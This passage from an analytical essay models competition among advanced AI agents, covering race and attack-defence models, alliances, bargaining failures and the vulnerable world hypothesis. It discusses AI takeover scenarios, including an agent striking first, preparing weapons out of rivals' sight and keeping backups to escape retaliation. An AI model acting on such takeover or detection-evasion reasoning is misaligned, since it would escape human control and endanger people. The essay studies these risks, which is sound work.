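|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 53% | 39% |
| m = 1 | 56% | 29% |
| m = 2 | 61% | 15% |
| m = 10 | 90% | 0.02% |

A higher m hurts the defender when k = 1 and helps it when k = 3. The break-even k is 1.25 at every level of m, including in the simple comparison of forces, which in effect assumes that m is infinite. The lecture notes separate the same two effects. They raise the ratio of efforts to the power m, then multiply it by a number representing one nation's superior fighting skill. That advantage stays with one nation, whereas k benefits whoever is defending.

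The repeated-round illustration leaves out k, since all resources are contested in every round and holding something is no easier than taking it. A strong defence would keep part of each side's holdings out of the contest. If both sides keep 90 percent of what they have in each round and fight only over the rest, the outcome is the same but takes much longer to reach. With m = 2, an equal start and c = 0.2, the value-keeper still eventually loses everything unless some of its holdings stay safe permanently or k is high enough to put it ahead in the fighting.

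### A head start in time

An agent can also gain control by acting before its rival is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model such races in a draft circulated for comment. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader prevails if its attack time is shorter than the lag time plus the defence time.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein represent guesses about them as normal distributions and calculate the probability that one agent prevails. In their first case, the lag averages 60 units of time, attack 6 and defence 3, and the probability is about 1. In their second, the lag averages 15, attack 30 and defence 3, so the leader's attack is on average 12 units too slow and the probability is about 0.003.

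The second figure depends heavily on how uncertain the lag is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the lag a standard deviation of 3. If the standard deviation were 15 and everything else stayed the same, the probability would rise from 0.3 percent to about 22 percent. The larger value seems easier to defend, because lags between AI projects depend on how many developers are competing and on whether capabilities improve in unpredictable jumps.

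They also describe a rougher method that needs only the order of the three times. One agent is sure to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long might put the probability of at least one of these conditions holding at 0.92. The probability that one agent wins is at least that high, because the leader can also win when neither time alone exceeds the attack time but their sum does.

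Takeoff, in this model, is the period in which a new AI agent becomes able to plan and carry out an attack or defence, and begins to pursue its goals autonomously. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein claim that its length makes no difference to whether one agent prevails. Both agents have to go through takeoff, so its length appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out:

takeoff time + attack time < takeoff time + lag time + defence time

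Bostrom argued that the shape of takeoff matters. Suppose two projects are six months apart, and each needs nine months to reach a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. This gap in capability makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, because a completed defence always works, however capable the attacker is.

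Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape could matter if success depended on relative capability. Speed could matter too. If both agents' capabilities double every month, a six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable as its rival, which gives it a 98 percent chance of winning under the ratio form with m = 1. If capabilities double once a year, the same lead makes it only 1.4 times as capable and gives it a 59 percent chance. Takeoff time is therefore irrelevant only if a finished defence is assumed to be perfect.

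The simple model makes eight assumptions:

- The leader can attack but not defend, and the other agent can defend but not attack.
- Each acts as soon as it can.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- There are only two agents.
- An attack always succeeds against an unfinished defence and always fails against a finished one.
- There is only one round.
- Neither agent knows what the other has chosen to do.
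- The agents cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions. Letting agents weigh what they could gain and lose by attacking changes little unless a failed attack carries a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. Allowing the trailing agent to attack also changes little, since its attack succeeds only if lag time plus attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attack less attractive, because an agent that turns out to be behind may lose everything while preparing to strike. Additional agents make total victory harder, since the leader must win every race. A leader with an independent 90 percent chance against each of nine rivals would defeat all of them only 39 percent of the time.

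The assumption about bargaining is harder to judge. War destroys resources, so two agents would normally do better to agree to the outcome of a war without fighting it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, reply that agents may hide their real strength, and that the leading agent could accept concessions and attack anyway. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that these problems are especially likely between AI and people. Two AI agents might be able to inspect each other's code or make binding promises, which would weaken both objections.

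Values that take resources to pursue can also decide the race. Suppose attack again takes ten days and defence six, but the second agent is only three days behind. Its defence is ready on day nine, a day before the attack. If it devotes a fifth of its resources to its values and its preparations slow down in proportion, the defence takes seven and a half days and is ready half a day too late.

### Whether many agents are safer than one

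Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold that multipolar outcomes are probably safer for people. Suppose each new AI agent has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one agent takes over, it has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If many survive, about a tenth will be aligned, and people will have some powerful advocates. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that lasting conflict between the agents could harm people as bystanders.

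The example assumes that each of the ten agents independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, which gives a 65 percent chance that at least one is. But if developers use similar training methods, the agents may be either all aligned or all misaligned. In that case, the chance of having an aligned agent is 10 percent whether one agent survives or all ten do, so having more agents adds no safety.

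The aligned agents must also survive the competition that follows. In a version of the repeated-round illustration with ten agents, all start with equal resources. One is aligned and has a value cost of 0.2, and the other nine put all their resources into fighting. The aligned agent ends up with 8 percent of all resources at m = 0.5 and 1.5 percent at m = 0.9. At m = 2, it has less than half a percent after three rounds, and its share is still falling. In that last case, people would have given up a one-in-ten chance of an aligned agent controlling everything and received almost nothing in return.

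Even the favourable case depends on what people want. If they mainly need to survive and live comfortably, a secure 8 percent of all resources is far better than a 10 percent chance of controlling everything. If the value of the future rises in proportion to the resources that aligned agents control, the gamble is slightly better.

The 10 percent figure may also be too high for the unipolar outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", in which the constraints that keep a system aligned make it somewhat less capable. Aligned agents would then be less likely to finish first, so a single winner would be less likely to be aligned than a randomly chosen agent. This strengthens the case for multipolar outcomes when m is low. But lower capability would also leave aligned agents further behind at the start of a contest when m is high and even a small deficit is fatal.

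## Whether agents can fight first and pursue their values later

In the repeated-round illustration, the value-keeper loses ground because it spends something on its values in every round. It could instead put everything into fighting until the contest is over and pursue its values afterwards. Its value cost would then be zero for as long as the contest lasted, the same as its rival's, and two agents that started level would stay level. (With m above 1 the tie would be fragile, since any accident could tip it.)

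### The case for waiting

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman compared two imaginary civilizations that start spreading through space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at close to top speed and turn to welfare only after reaching the most distant galaxies they could. Until then, they would only need to carry an instruction to do so. Self-replicating probes would hold enormous amounts of data anyway, so Shulman supposed that the instruction might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

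Such a small handicap is harmless only if the probes eventually run out of space to claim. If they could keep spreading forever, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so selection has little time to favour the faster probes. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that the plan could succeed but pointed out that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

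In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano applied the same reasoning to goals in general. If one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself, both must first gather resources and protect themselves. Selection then favours patience over selfishness. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth. One's wealth grows by 5 percent a year, while the other spends enough to hold growth to 4 percent. The spender owns 28 percent of their combined wealth after a century and less than 0.01 percent after a thousand years, whatever the patient investor eventually wants the money for.

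Christiano gives two reasons why history looks different. Animals and human organisations rarely plan backwards from distant outcomes, so those that expand mostly have a direct drive to do so. They also cannot pass on their goals accurately, because children form their own values and foundations have to hire staff who bring theirs. Machines that plan far ahead and copy their goals exactly would have neither of these limitations. When a reader asked whether people's values would survive long enough to be built into such machines, Christiano put the chance above 50 percent but below 90.

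Christiano also expected patience to favour altruism, because people's wishes for the distant future tend to be less selfish than their wishes for next year. That step is weaker, because patience helps an agent that wants paperclips as much as it helps an altruistic one. The argument therefore shows at most that the mix of long-term goals that exists when the race begins will be preserved. A later critique, *Should we expect the future to be good*, argues that too many unknown factors interact for anyone to put a precise probability on a good future.

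### Strategy-stealing

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, restated the idea for a world with unaligned AI. The assumption is that for any plan such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching plan that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence", which is influence they can later use for whatever they want. Christiano offered this as a premise that an argument might use, and then looked for ways it could fail.

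The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, without having to spy on the second player. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the idea, asked how an aligned AI could copy a plan it could not observe or understand. Christiano answered that it would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find the plan.

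Christiano took the symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose people with aligned AI control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. The people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, and each group draws its actions from the same mix of strategies as that AI. If the game treats all players alike, each of the 100 parties can expect the same share, so the people can expect 99 percent in total.

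Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* proves a version of this for games in which players' shares of the prize are never negative and always add up to one. A coalition with at least n/(n + 1) of the players, where n is a whole number, can expect at least n/(n + 1) of the prize if it knows its opponents' strategies. The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with 60 percent of the players can count on only half the prize, because it has enough players to form only one group as large as the other 40 percent.

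In some games it gets no more than that. Suppose five players each have a dollar and choose red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common colour gives up their dollar, and the other players share that money. Two players who agree to choose different colours together end up with at least half of the five dollars, whatever the other three do.

Smaller coalitions are guaranteed nothing. In Taylor's example, the players who choose the most popular action split a prize. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree on one of 10,000 actions, picked at random, each outsider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching it and sharing the prize. The result is therefore reassuring if agents with values that put them at a disadvantage in competition make up 99 percent of the population, but if they make up 1 percent, they may get almost nothing, however patient they are.

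Taylor also saw a problem in applying the proof to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. A group in the desert that wants to copy an AI beside a river has to copy how the AI plans for its circumstances, because the same actions may not work in the desert. Taylor thought it far from obvious how to do that.

### Why the wait must end in safety

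An agent that postpones its values must eventually spend resources on them, and the inequality for an attacker that will use all its resources then applies again. If two equal agents have both waited and k is only 1, whichever spends first becomes weaker, so both must keep waiting indefinitely. Postponement therefore removes the need for a high k only during the race.

A reader of Shulman's essay argued that unless agents can defend captured star systems efficiently, they will have to put everything into attack and defence. Shulman answered that the distances between stars are very large, and that an agent could at least use up a system's resources quickly. Using up resources quickly helps an agent that wants something it can produce at once, such as a burst of computation, but not one that wants a civilization to last for a trillion years.

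An agent that stops competing will also hold a shrinking share of total resources. Hanson argued in *On Evolved Values* that those content to pursue their present values with their present resources must accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer. This decline can be harmless if defence is secure, because the agent may keep everything it had while others grow. Otherwise, their growth raises r until they defeat the agent.

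The agents must also be willing to wait, and people often are not. Christiano suggested counting only people's long-term preferences, which would give a more patient AI a one-time advantage. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. The size of the loss depends on how impatient people are. Suppose people hold 99 percent of all resources and an AI holds the rest. If people commit half of their resources to the long run, the AI's share of long-run influence rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. If they commit only a hundredth, it rises to about half.

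### Where the symmetry breaks down

Christiano listed eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail. Some arise because the real world is not zero-sum. War, for example, can destroy resources, which gives an advantage to whichever side minds the loss least.

Suppose a careful agent and a reckless one compete for control of the world. Both value winning at 3. The careful agent values its rival's victory at 2, since it would much rather live under the rival than see everything destroyed. The reckless agent values every outcome except its own victory at 0. The agents move in turn, and each can concede, pass or strike. A strike wins 60 percent of the time and otherwise destroys everything. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

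If the careful agent moves first and passes, the reckless one will strike, because a 60 percent chance of 3 is worth more to it than a 50 percent chance. The careful agent's options then have these values:

| First move by the careful agent | Value to it |
|---|---|
| Pass | 1.2 |
| Strike | 1.8 |
| Concede | 2.0 |

So the careful agent concedes without a fight, although the two are equally strong. Moving second would not help it, because the reckless agent would strike at once. It also cannot gain by copying the threat, because it has more to lose than the reckless agent if the threat is carried out.

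Groups with a small stake in the world also have less reason to protect it. A group that holds 1 percent of all resources and gambles with everyone's survival bears about 1 percent of the expected loss. Christiano did not consider this a large problem, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it through recklessness. Dai responded that some people do want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, since they only need to be able to destroy, while everyone else must also be able to hold on to something.

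Some goals are easier to delegate than others. A developer can check whether an AI has raised a company's sales far more easily than whether it has improved customers' lives, so the first goal is easier to train into an AI. The same is true of institutions, and groups also unite more easily around a simple aim. Christiano found the difficulty of alignment the most striking of the eleven failures. An agent whose goals are hard to delegate can't remove this problem by being patient, because it is at a disadvantage while it is still gathering resources.

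Moral limits on tactics have a similar effect. An agent that will not lie or steal cannot copy a plan that depends on lying and stealing. Dai added that the quickest way to gain resources might be to run programs that suffer, and that a rival might choose such a method so that others could not follow. Christiano doubted that a rival could do this on purpose. Less extreme limits also matter, because an agent that objects to a method in itself defeats part of its own purpose by using that method now to do good later.

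Agents that care about living people have to keep them alive during the contest. People need air, food and protection from disease, and an opponent without such dependants can attack all three. Some people also want to stay in touch with the world without being manipulated. Meeting these needs acts like a value cost that the agent cannot postpone. In the repeated-round illustration, even a value cost of 5 percent is fatal once m reaches 1.

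Human oversight may be a further handicap. Dai saw a basic tension between respecting users' wishes, including their mistakes, and competing as well as possible. An AI that follows only plans its users can understand cannot adopt the subtlest plans of an unaligned rival. Christiano answered that the users' instruction could be as broad as gaining flexible influence and leaving them in control of it, and that the AI could judge which resources were useful as well as any rival could. This works only if someone can build an AI that gathers that much power and still hands it back, and Dai wanted a detailed account of how that would happen.

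### Rivals that do not want to stop

Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that people discussing competition often fail to distinguish the problem where all parties would like to stop competing so wastefully from the problem where at least one party likes the waste.

Suppose two agents each own half of one territory and race for a second of the same size, which they divide in proportion to the resources each uses up in the race. If each wants to own as much as possible at the end, its best choice is to use up half of what it has, and both finish with three quarters of a territory. Each would finish with a whole territory if they made a binding agreement to split the second one evenly without racing. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier.

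If one of them is replaced by an agent with locust-like values, that agent uses up everything it owns in the race. If the other does the same, it gets half of the second territory and has nothing left of the first. It does better to use up about 0.21 of a territory, which leaves it with 0.59 in total, but the locust-like agent then takes 71 percent of the second territory and starts the next race ahead. An agent that cared only about the size of its holdings might call off the race if it were given that 71 percent. One that values consumption and growth for their own sake has no reason to hold back, so the other agent can offer it nothing in return for restraint. The same applies to an arms race with an agent that likes building weapons.

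Carlsmith conceded that the argument is slightly unfair, because he can choose whichever rival values cause the most trouble. Locust-like values are an odd case, constructed by supposing that someone wants for its own sake the thing that others would agree to avoid. A rival with bad aims could just as well have moral scruples, or fragile dependants of its own. The process that produces competitors might never produce locust-like ones, which Carlsmith counted as a reason for hope.

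If such agents could arise and defence is weak, the usual remedy is to prevent them from being created or growing powerful. That could mean limiting reproduction, space settlement, new technology and military forces. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening and compares them to Cronus swallowing his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Whoever enforced the limits might become a tyrant, or might protect its own position and end growth and learning. The limits might also fail, since they would have to survive unforeseen changes and rivalries within the enforcing power.

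Carlsmith nonetheless thinks that the best futures probably require a good deal of this control, at least over locust-like values. Much of it would be unnecessary if space favours defence over attack, as some estimates suggest, or if competition itself tends to produce cooperative values.

### Keeping a goal through the wait

An agent that fights for a million years before acting on its values must still have those values at the end. Assadi describes how competition could prevent this by changing what the competitors want before they are free to choose their future, which may one day happen. Assadi also explains why advanced AI might resist such change. It need not age or die, it could correct errors in its stored goals, and its owners could restore an earlier version if the goals drifted.

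Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, doubts that agents could easily preserve their goals. He accepts that they have a strong reason to try, and that a civilization that once succeeded might continue to do so. But an AI's goals may emerge from many interacting parts, as they do in a human brain or an economy, rather than sit in one place where the AI can guard them. Without great effort, they could also drift faster than people's goals have, because software is easier to edit.

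Self-improvement makes it harder for an agent to keep its goals. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI which does not prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong over a billion changes. To have a 99 percent chance of keeping its goals through that many changes, the AI needs a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per change. Tomasik suspects that systems whose changes can be proved correct will be less able to learn freely, and competition may force agents to upgrade before they have checked.

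Even agents with perfectly stable goals may not keep their shares of power. In 2014 Christiano suggested that the distribution of influence might settle down once machines produce most new wealth, because machines take on their owners' goals more faithfully than employees do. Tomasik replied that investors who back different companies get different returns, that wars and revolutions destroy property unevenly, and that coalitions form to take wealth from particular groups. Christiano accepted that shares would stay constant only on average. Diversity of values can still disappear under that condition. If ten equal agents gamble against one another at fair odds until one owns everything, each starts with an expected final share of 10 percent, but nine end with nothing.

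### Whether the means becomes the goal

The dispute is over whether an agent's success will stop depending on what it ultimately wants. One side argues that it won't, because agents that value hard work tend to beat agents that value leisure. The other side replies that a sufficiently far-sighted agent that values leisure will work just as hard now and rest later. The first side answers that such an agent must make sure that every copy, colony and upgraded version of itself still wants leisure. An agent that is happy for any successor to hold power can skip these checks, copy itself more freely and adopt untested designs sooner.

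Historical evidence partly supports both sides. Countries have lost control of their colonies and mercenaries, yet some of those colonies became very influential and spread much of the parent country's culture. The most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to keep their members' beliefs from changing. However, an agent that did not care at all whether its successors resembled it would leave few that did, so competition probably favours agents that keep their values moderately stable. It may favour less stability while there is new territory or technology to seize, since speed then brings the largest rewards, and more once everything has an owner. If so, postponed values are most at risk during the race to seize these things.

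Growth could also gradually replace the goal it was meant to serve. Christiano noted that organisations which value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand as a means without compromising their values. Carlsmith sees a similar pressure on agents generally, because one that comes to value power in itself may gain an advantage. Selection can favour agents that value expansion for its own sake or agents patient enough to expand now and pursue their values later. Early AI systems may be as short-sighted as people, in which case selection would act mainly on their values. The sooner very patient agents appear, the fewer generations there are for selection to change agents' values.

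A postponed value is also unusually easy to lose without anyone noticing. While Shulman's probes are still expanding, the instruction to create welfare has no effect on what they do, so a probe that has lost it behaves exactly like the others and may even be a trillionth faster. The only protection is deliberate checking. Shulman expected redundant copies and error-correcting codes to make harmful mutations far rarer than in living things. Those methods work well for a file that never changes, but an agent that redesigns its own mind has the harder task of working out what the old instruction means to each new version of itself.

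## Alliances for defence, and attackers they cannot deter

An agent that keeps its values intact until the race ends may still find itself outnumbered. The agent with a value cost of 0.2 needed a k of at least 11.25 against nine others of its own size, but allies can lower that figure. If five of the ten agents defend one another, and each still spends a fifth of its resources on its values, they have 5 × 0.8 = 4 units of defence between them. The other five can attack with 5 units, so k needs to be only 1.25, the same as in a contest between two equal agents. When n of the ten join the pact, the requirement is

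k ≥ (10 − n) ÷ (n(1 − c))

| Members of the pact | Attackers | k needed (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.83 |

With six members, the pact can hold even if defence is slightly harder than attack.

This assumes that help always arrives in time. If the five members cannot reinforce one another, the attackers can attack them one at a time, so each needs a k of 6.25. If each can send half of its defence to whichever member is under attack, that member has 2.4 units of defence and needs a k of about 2.1. AI agents can share a software repair almost instantly, but machines that guard a power plant need time to travel to another member.

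The attackers have to cooperate too. Agents that care only about their own growth have no reason to spare their partners once the defenders are gone, and the partners know this. Nine hostile agents may therefore never combine into a force nine times the defender's size, although copies of one AI with a shared goal would find it much easier to combine.

### What holds a pact together

The allies protect each member whether or not it contributes. With k = 2, the five allies need 2.5 units of defence and can supply 4, so the pact survives if one member contributes nothing but fails if two do. With k = 1.25, they need all 4 units, so a member that shirks immediately exposes itself to attack. Free-riding is therefore most tempting when defence is easy enough to leave a surplus but too hard for agents to manage alone.

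Experiments with language models show the same temptation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which cooperation benefits the group but each player gains by not cooperating. In the public goods game, three players get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if nobody does, while a lone free-rider gets 2. When the models played a game only once, they consistently chose not to cooperate.

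The models cooperated more when the rules gave them a reason to. The most effective mechanisms were contracts, which moved payments between players according to what each did, and mediators, which acted for every player who delegated to them. Repeated play also helped, but much less when partners changed. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection in favour of the models that earned most, cooperation increased under these mechanisms. This suggests that competition need not destroy a pact if the pact rewards loyalty. However, the experiment enforced the contracts, and independent AI agents might have nobody to do that. They would then have to punish free-riders themselves, and each would prefer to leave that to another member.

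Unequal power also strains alliances. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) placed four language-model agents in a twelve-round game over a shared resource and gave some more control than others. Cooperation that worked among equals did not carry over to these unequal groups. The agents could not talk, punish or form coalitions, so the game left out most of what a real alliance would rely on.

Pacts can also collapse quickly. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models a dispute over Greenland and predicts that a strong ally will apply pressure and a weak one will give in. It also predicts that defection can spread through a coalition once it falls below a threshold size. The pact of five has such a threshold. With k = 1.6, it survives if one member becomes neutral. If that member joins the attackers instead, the remaining four have defence worth 5.12 units of attack against the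 attackers' 6, so each has a reason to leave before the fighting starts.

### Why agents might fight when a deal is better

A pact deters attack by making war unprofitable, yet states often fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how rational leaders could do this. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning, and war would use up $20 on each side. Each can expect $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If A would win with probability p, and the sides' losses from war are wA and wB as shares of the prize, the shares for A that both prefer to war lie between

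p − wA and p + wB

This range exists no matter how strong either side is, as long as the sides can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling or fighting for its own sake.

One reason states fail to agree on a division within the range is private information. If each side is sure it will win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Rational leaders with the same information should agree on the odds, so their disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other does not. They cannot resolve it by telling each other what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a plan built on it. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had merely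 announced its chances, and explaining the plan could have ruined it.

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states cannot always commit to keeping an agreement. Two gunslingers might prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because a victim cannot retaliate later. If whoever strikes first in the $100 dispute wins 75 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars, since European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. A smaller first-strike advantage can still leave so little room for agreement that other problems lead to war.

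Not every offensive advantage has this effect. If technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, states that care mostly about survival may become more cautious. Some AI agents could likewise become less willing to start a war, even though war would be more dangerous for the loser.

Shifts in power create another version of the problem, which directly affects agents with values that take resources to uphold. Suppose some resources yield 10 units a year, and an agent values each year's yield at nine tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 100 to it. The agent has a 50 percent chance of winning a war for the resources now, but only a 20 percent chance from next year, because its rival is growing. War would use up 20 units, so attacking now is worth 50 − 20 = 30. If the agent waits, the rival can offer it at most this year's 10 units.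 Next year a war would be worth 20 − 20 = 0 to the agent, so the rival could demand everything, and it can't credibly promise now that it won't. The agent therefore attacks now, because waiting would get it at most 10 units.

An agent that spends resources on its values may well be declining relative to its rivals, which gives it a motive to strike first even if its values are peaceful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to states and claims there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. The growing side can sometimes prevent such a war by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over. Concessions by the declining side are riskier. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. An agent that gives up computing power to keep the peace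 likewise strengthens its rival for the next dispute.

### What AI could ease or worsen

AI agents may be able to prove things that people cannot. Assadi suggests that they could demonstrate their strength without exposing their weaknesses by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They could also deposit resources that they would lose if they broke an agreement, or jointly build "treaty bots" to enforce it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds assurance contracts, which typically bind each party only if enough others sign. These suit a defence pact because no agent has to commit before the pact is large enough to work.

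However, it is hard for rivals to trust systems they build together. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads and hid deliberate flaws in it. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead. If future AI agents resemble today's neural networks, reading their code may reveal little more about their intentions than a brain scan reveals about a person's.

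Sharing information also creates dangers. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that parties cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have seen it. An ally that inspects a member's defences learns how to defeat them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) offers a partial answer, since an AI could commit itself to erasing private information, which people cannot do at will. But openness can do harm even when no ally betrays another. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which a well-informed AI that wants to help a defender leaves the defender worse off than it would be without the AI, because the AI cannot credibly promise to stay silent. If strong agents always prove their strength, others may also take an agent's silence as a sign that it is weak.

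An agent that can bind itself to defend an ally can also bind itself to destroy a city unless it gets what it wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of "commitment races", in which agents hurry to bind themselves first and end up with commitments that cannot all be kept. Its historical example is Perimeter, the Soviet system built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was dead or disabled. Perimeter made retaliation credible by leaving little chance for anyone to stop it. Better ways to make binding commitments therefore help alliances most when agents can also restrict which commitments others make.

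### The attacker's dilemma

Security specialists often say that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. In 2009, one of them, Richard Bejtlich, described the reverse as the "intruder's dilemma": an intruder has to stay hidden throughout, while the defender needs to notice only one sign of it. A 2026 argument extends this to a world of many powers. Such a world can be stable without a ruler if attackers face a dilemma of their own, because others are likely to catch or stop them before they benefit. Leaving aside the resources that the attack uses up, an attack does not pay when

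chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + loss if caught)

An agent that could capture 0.6 units, but would lose its own 1 unit if the others caught it, should hold back once the chance of detection exceeds 37.5 percent. It is hard to keep the chance below that level in a large plot. If an attack takes twenty steps and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it, the others will detect it 64 percent of the time. Every accomplice is another possible informer. Defenders can also keep their detection methods secret so that attackers overestimate the risk. This kind of protection requires only enough allies who will respond, not a high k at the point of attack.

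The argument holds only if the others survive to punish the attacker and the punishment hurts it. A far more capable AI might prepare new weapons underground or in space, out of its rivals' sight, and keep backup copies that no retaliation could reach. If the backups reduced its loss from 1 unit to 0.1, the others would have to catch it 86 percent of the time to deter it. The dilemma is therefore strongest while capabilities are roughly equal and everyone's assets are within reach, and it could disappear during a rapid takeoff.

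### What allies may do to each other's values

Allies have a reason to merge their goals, because sharing a goal is the simplest way to remove mistrust. Assadi notes that a group whose members share one goal has no collective action problem in the strict sense. If five of the ten agents adopt a single compromise goal, the world has six goals instead of ten, without any conquest. The loss may be mild if the compromise gives each original value its former fifth of a unit. It is much worse for values that do not survive compromise, such as a wish to leave a region untouched.

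Allies that keep separate goals may still restrict how each member pursues its own. At k = 1.25, the pact of five needs 4 of its 5 units for defence. If one member spends 40 percent of its resources on its values, the other four can spend only 15 percent each. Members therefore have a reason to cap one another's spending on values, and to inspect one another's goals in case a member is turning into an agent that wants only growth. At k = 5, the pact needs just 1 unit, and every member could spend 80 percent on its values. Easier defence thus protects diversity within an alliance as well as the alliance itself. Where defence is harder, a weak agent may have to accept supervision by its allies to avoid being conquered.

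### Attackers that want only to destroy

Profit-seeking attackers have little use for a weapon that leaves nothing to capture, except to threaten others or strike before a rival does. An agent that values destruction for its own sake may use it anyway. Pooled defence offers no protection if such a weapon is hard to stop and needs to get through only once. A larger alliance may be less safe, because each new member could use the weapon.

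Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed such common materials, and somebody would have rediscovered any secret. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

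- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". Punishment cannot deter them, even if the authorities are certain to catch every one. In the inequality above, the loss if caught is close to zero for such an agent, so only the certainty of being stopped in time would deter it.

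Even if such agents are rare, a large population may well include one. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1 percent chance of wanting destruction, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Reducing that to 1 percent would require a rate of about one in 100,000 per agent. As with alignment, these figures assume the agents are independent. If all 1,000 are copies of one model, the chance may be little higher than for a single copy.

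Improving agents' motives may reduce the risk of catastrophe only slightly. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 of the world's eight billion, belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", those who would destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them. Halving the residual would still leave thousands of people, and Bostrom suggests it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a future weapon would take one such person or many. Improving motives would help more in a small population of AI agents whose makers can test each design.

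Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody had produced data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, and warned against basing policy on unlikely extremes. The lack of data is a fair objection to claims about a present trend, but a single discovery could create the danger without any earlier trend.

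### How many powerholders are best

More independent agents mean more chances of a destroyer, but also more chances of someone unusually good. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to compare the two. It imagines powerholders who differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen people do. Most are "easygoers", who care little about distant galaxies. A few "bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with what is truly valuable, and a few "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. Since easygoers leave distant space cheap, the future achieves a share of its possible value equal to

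bodhisattvas ÷ (bodhisattvas + rivals)

Forethought estimates that bodhisattvas make up between one in four and one in a million people. Each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders therefore brings roughly the same expected gain, up to about a million powerholders, beyond which further increases add little.

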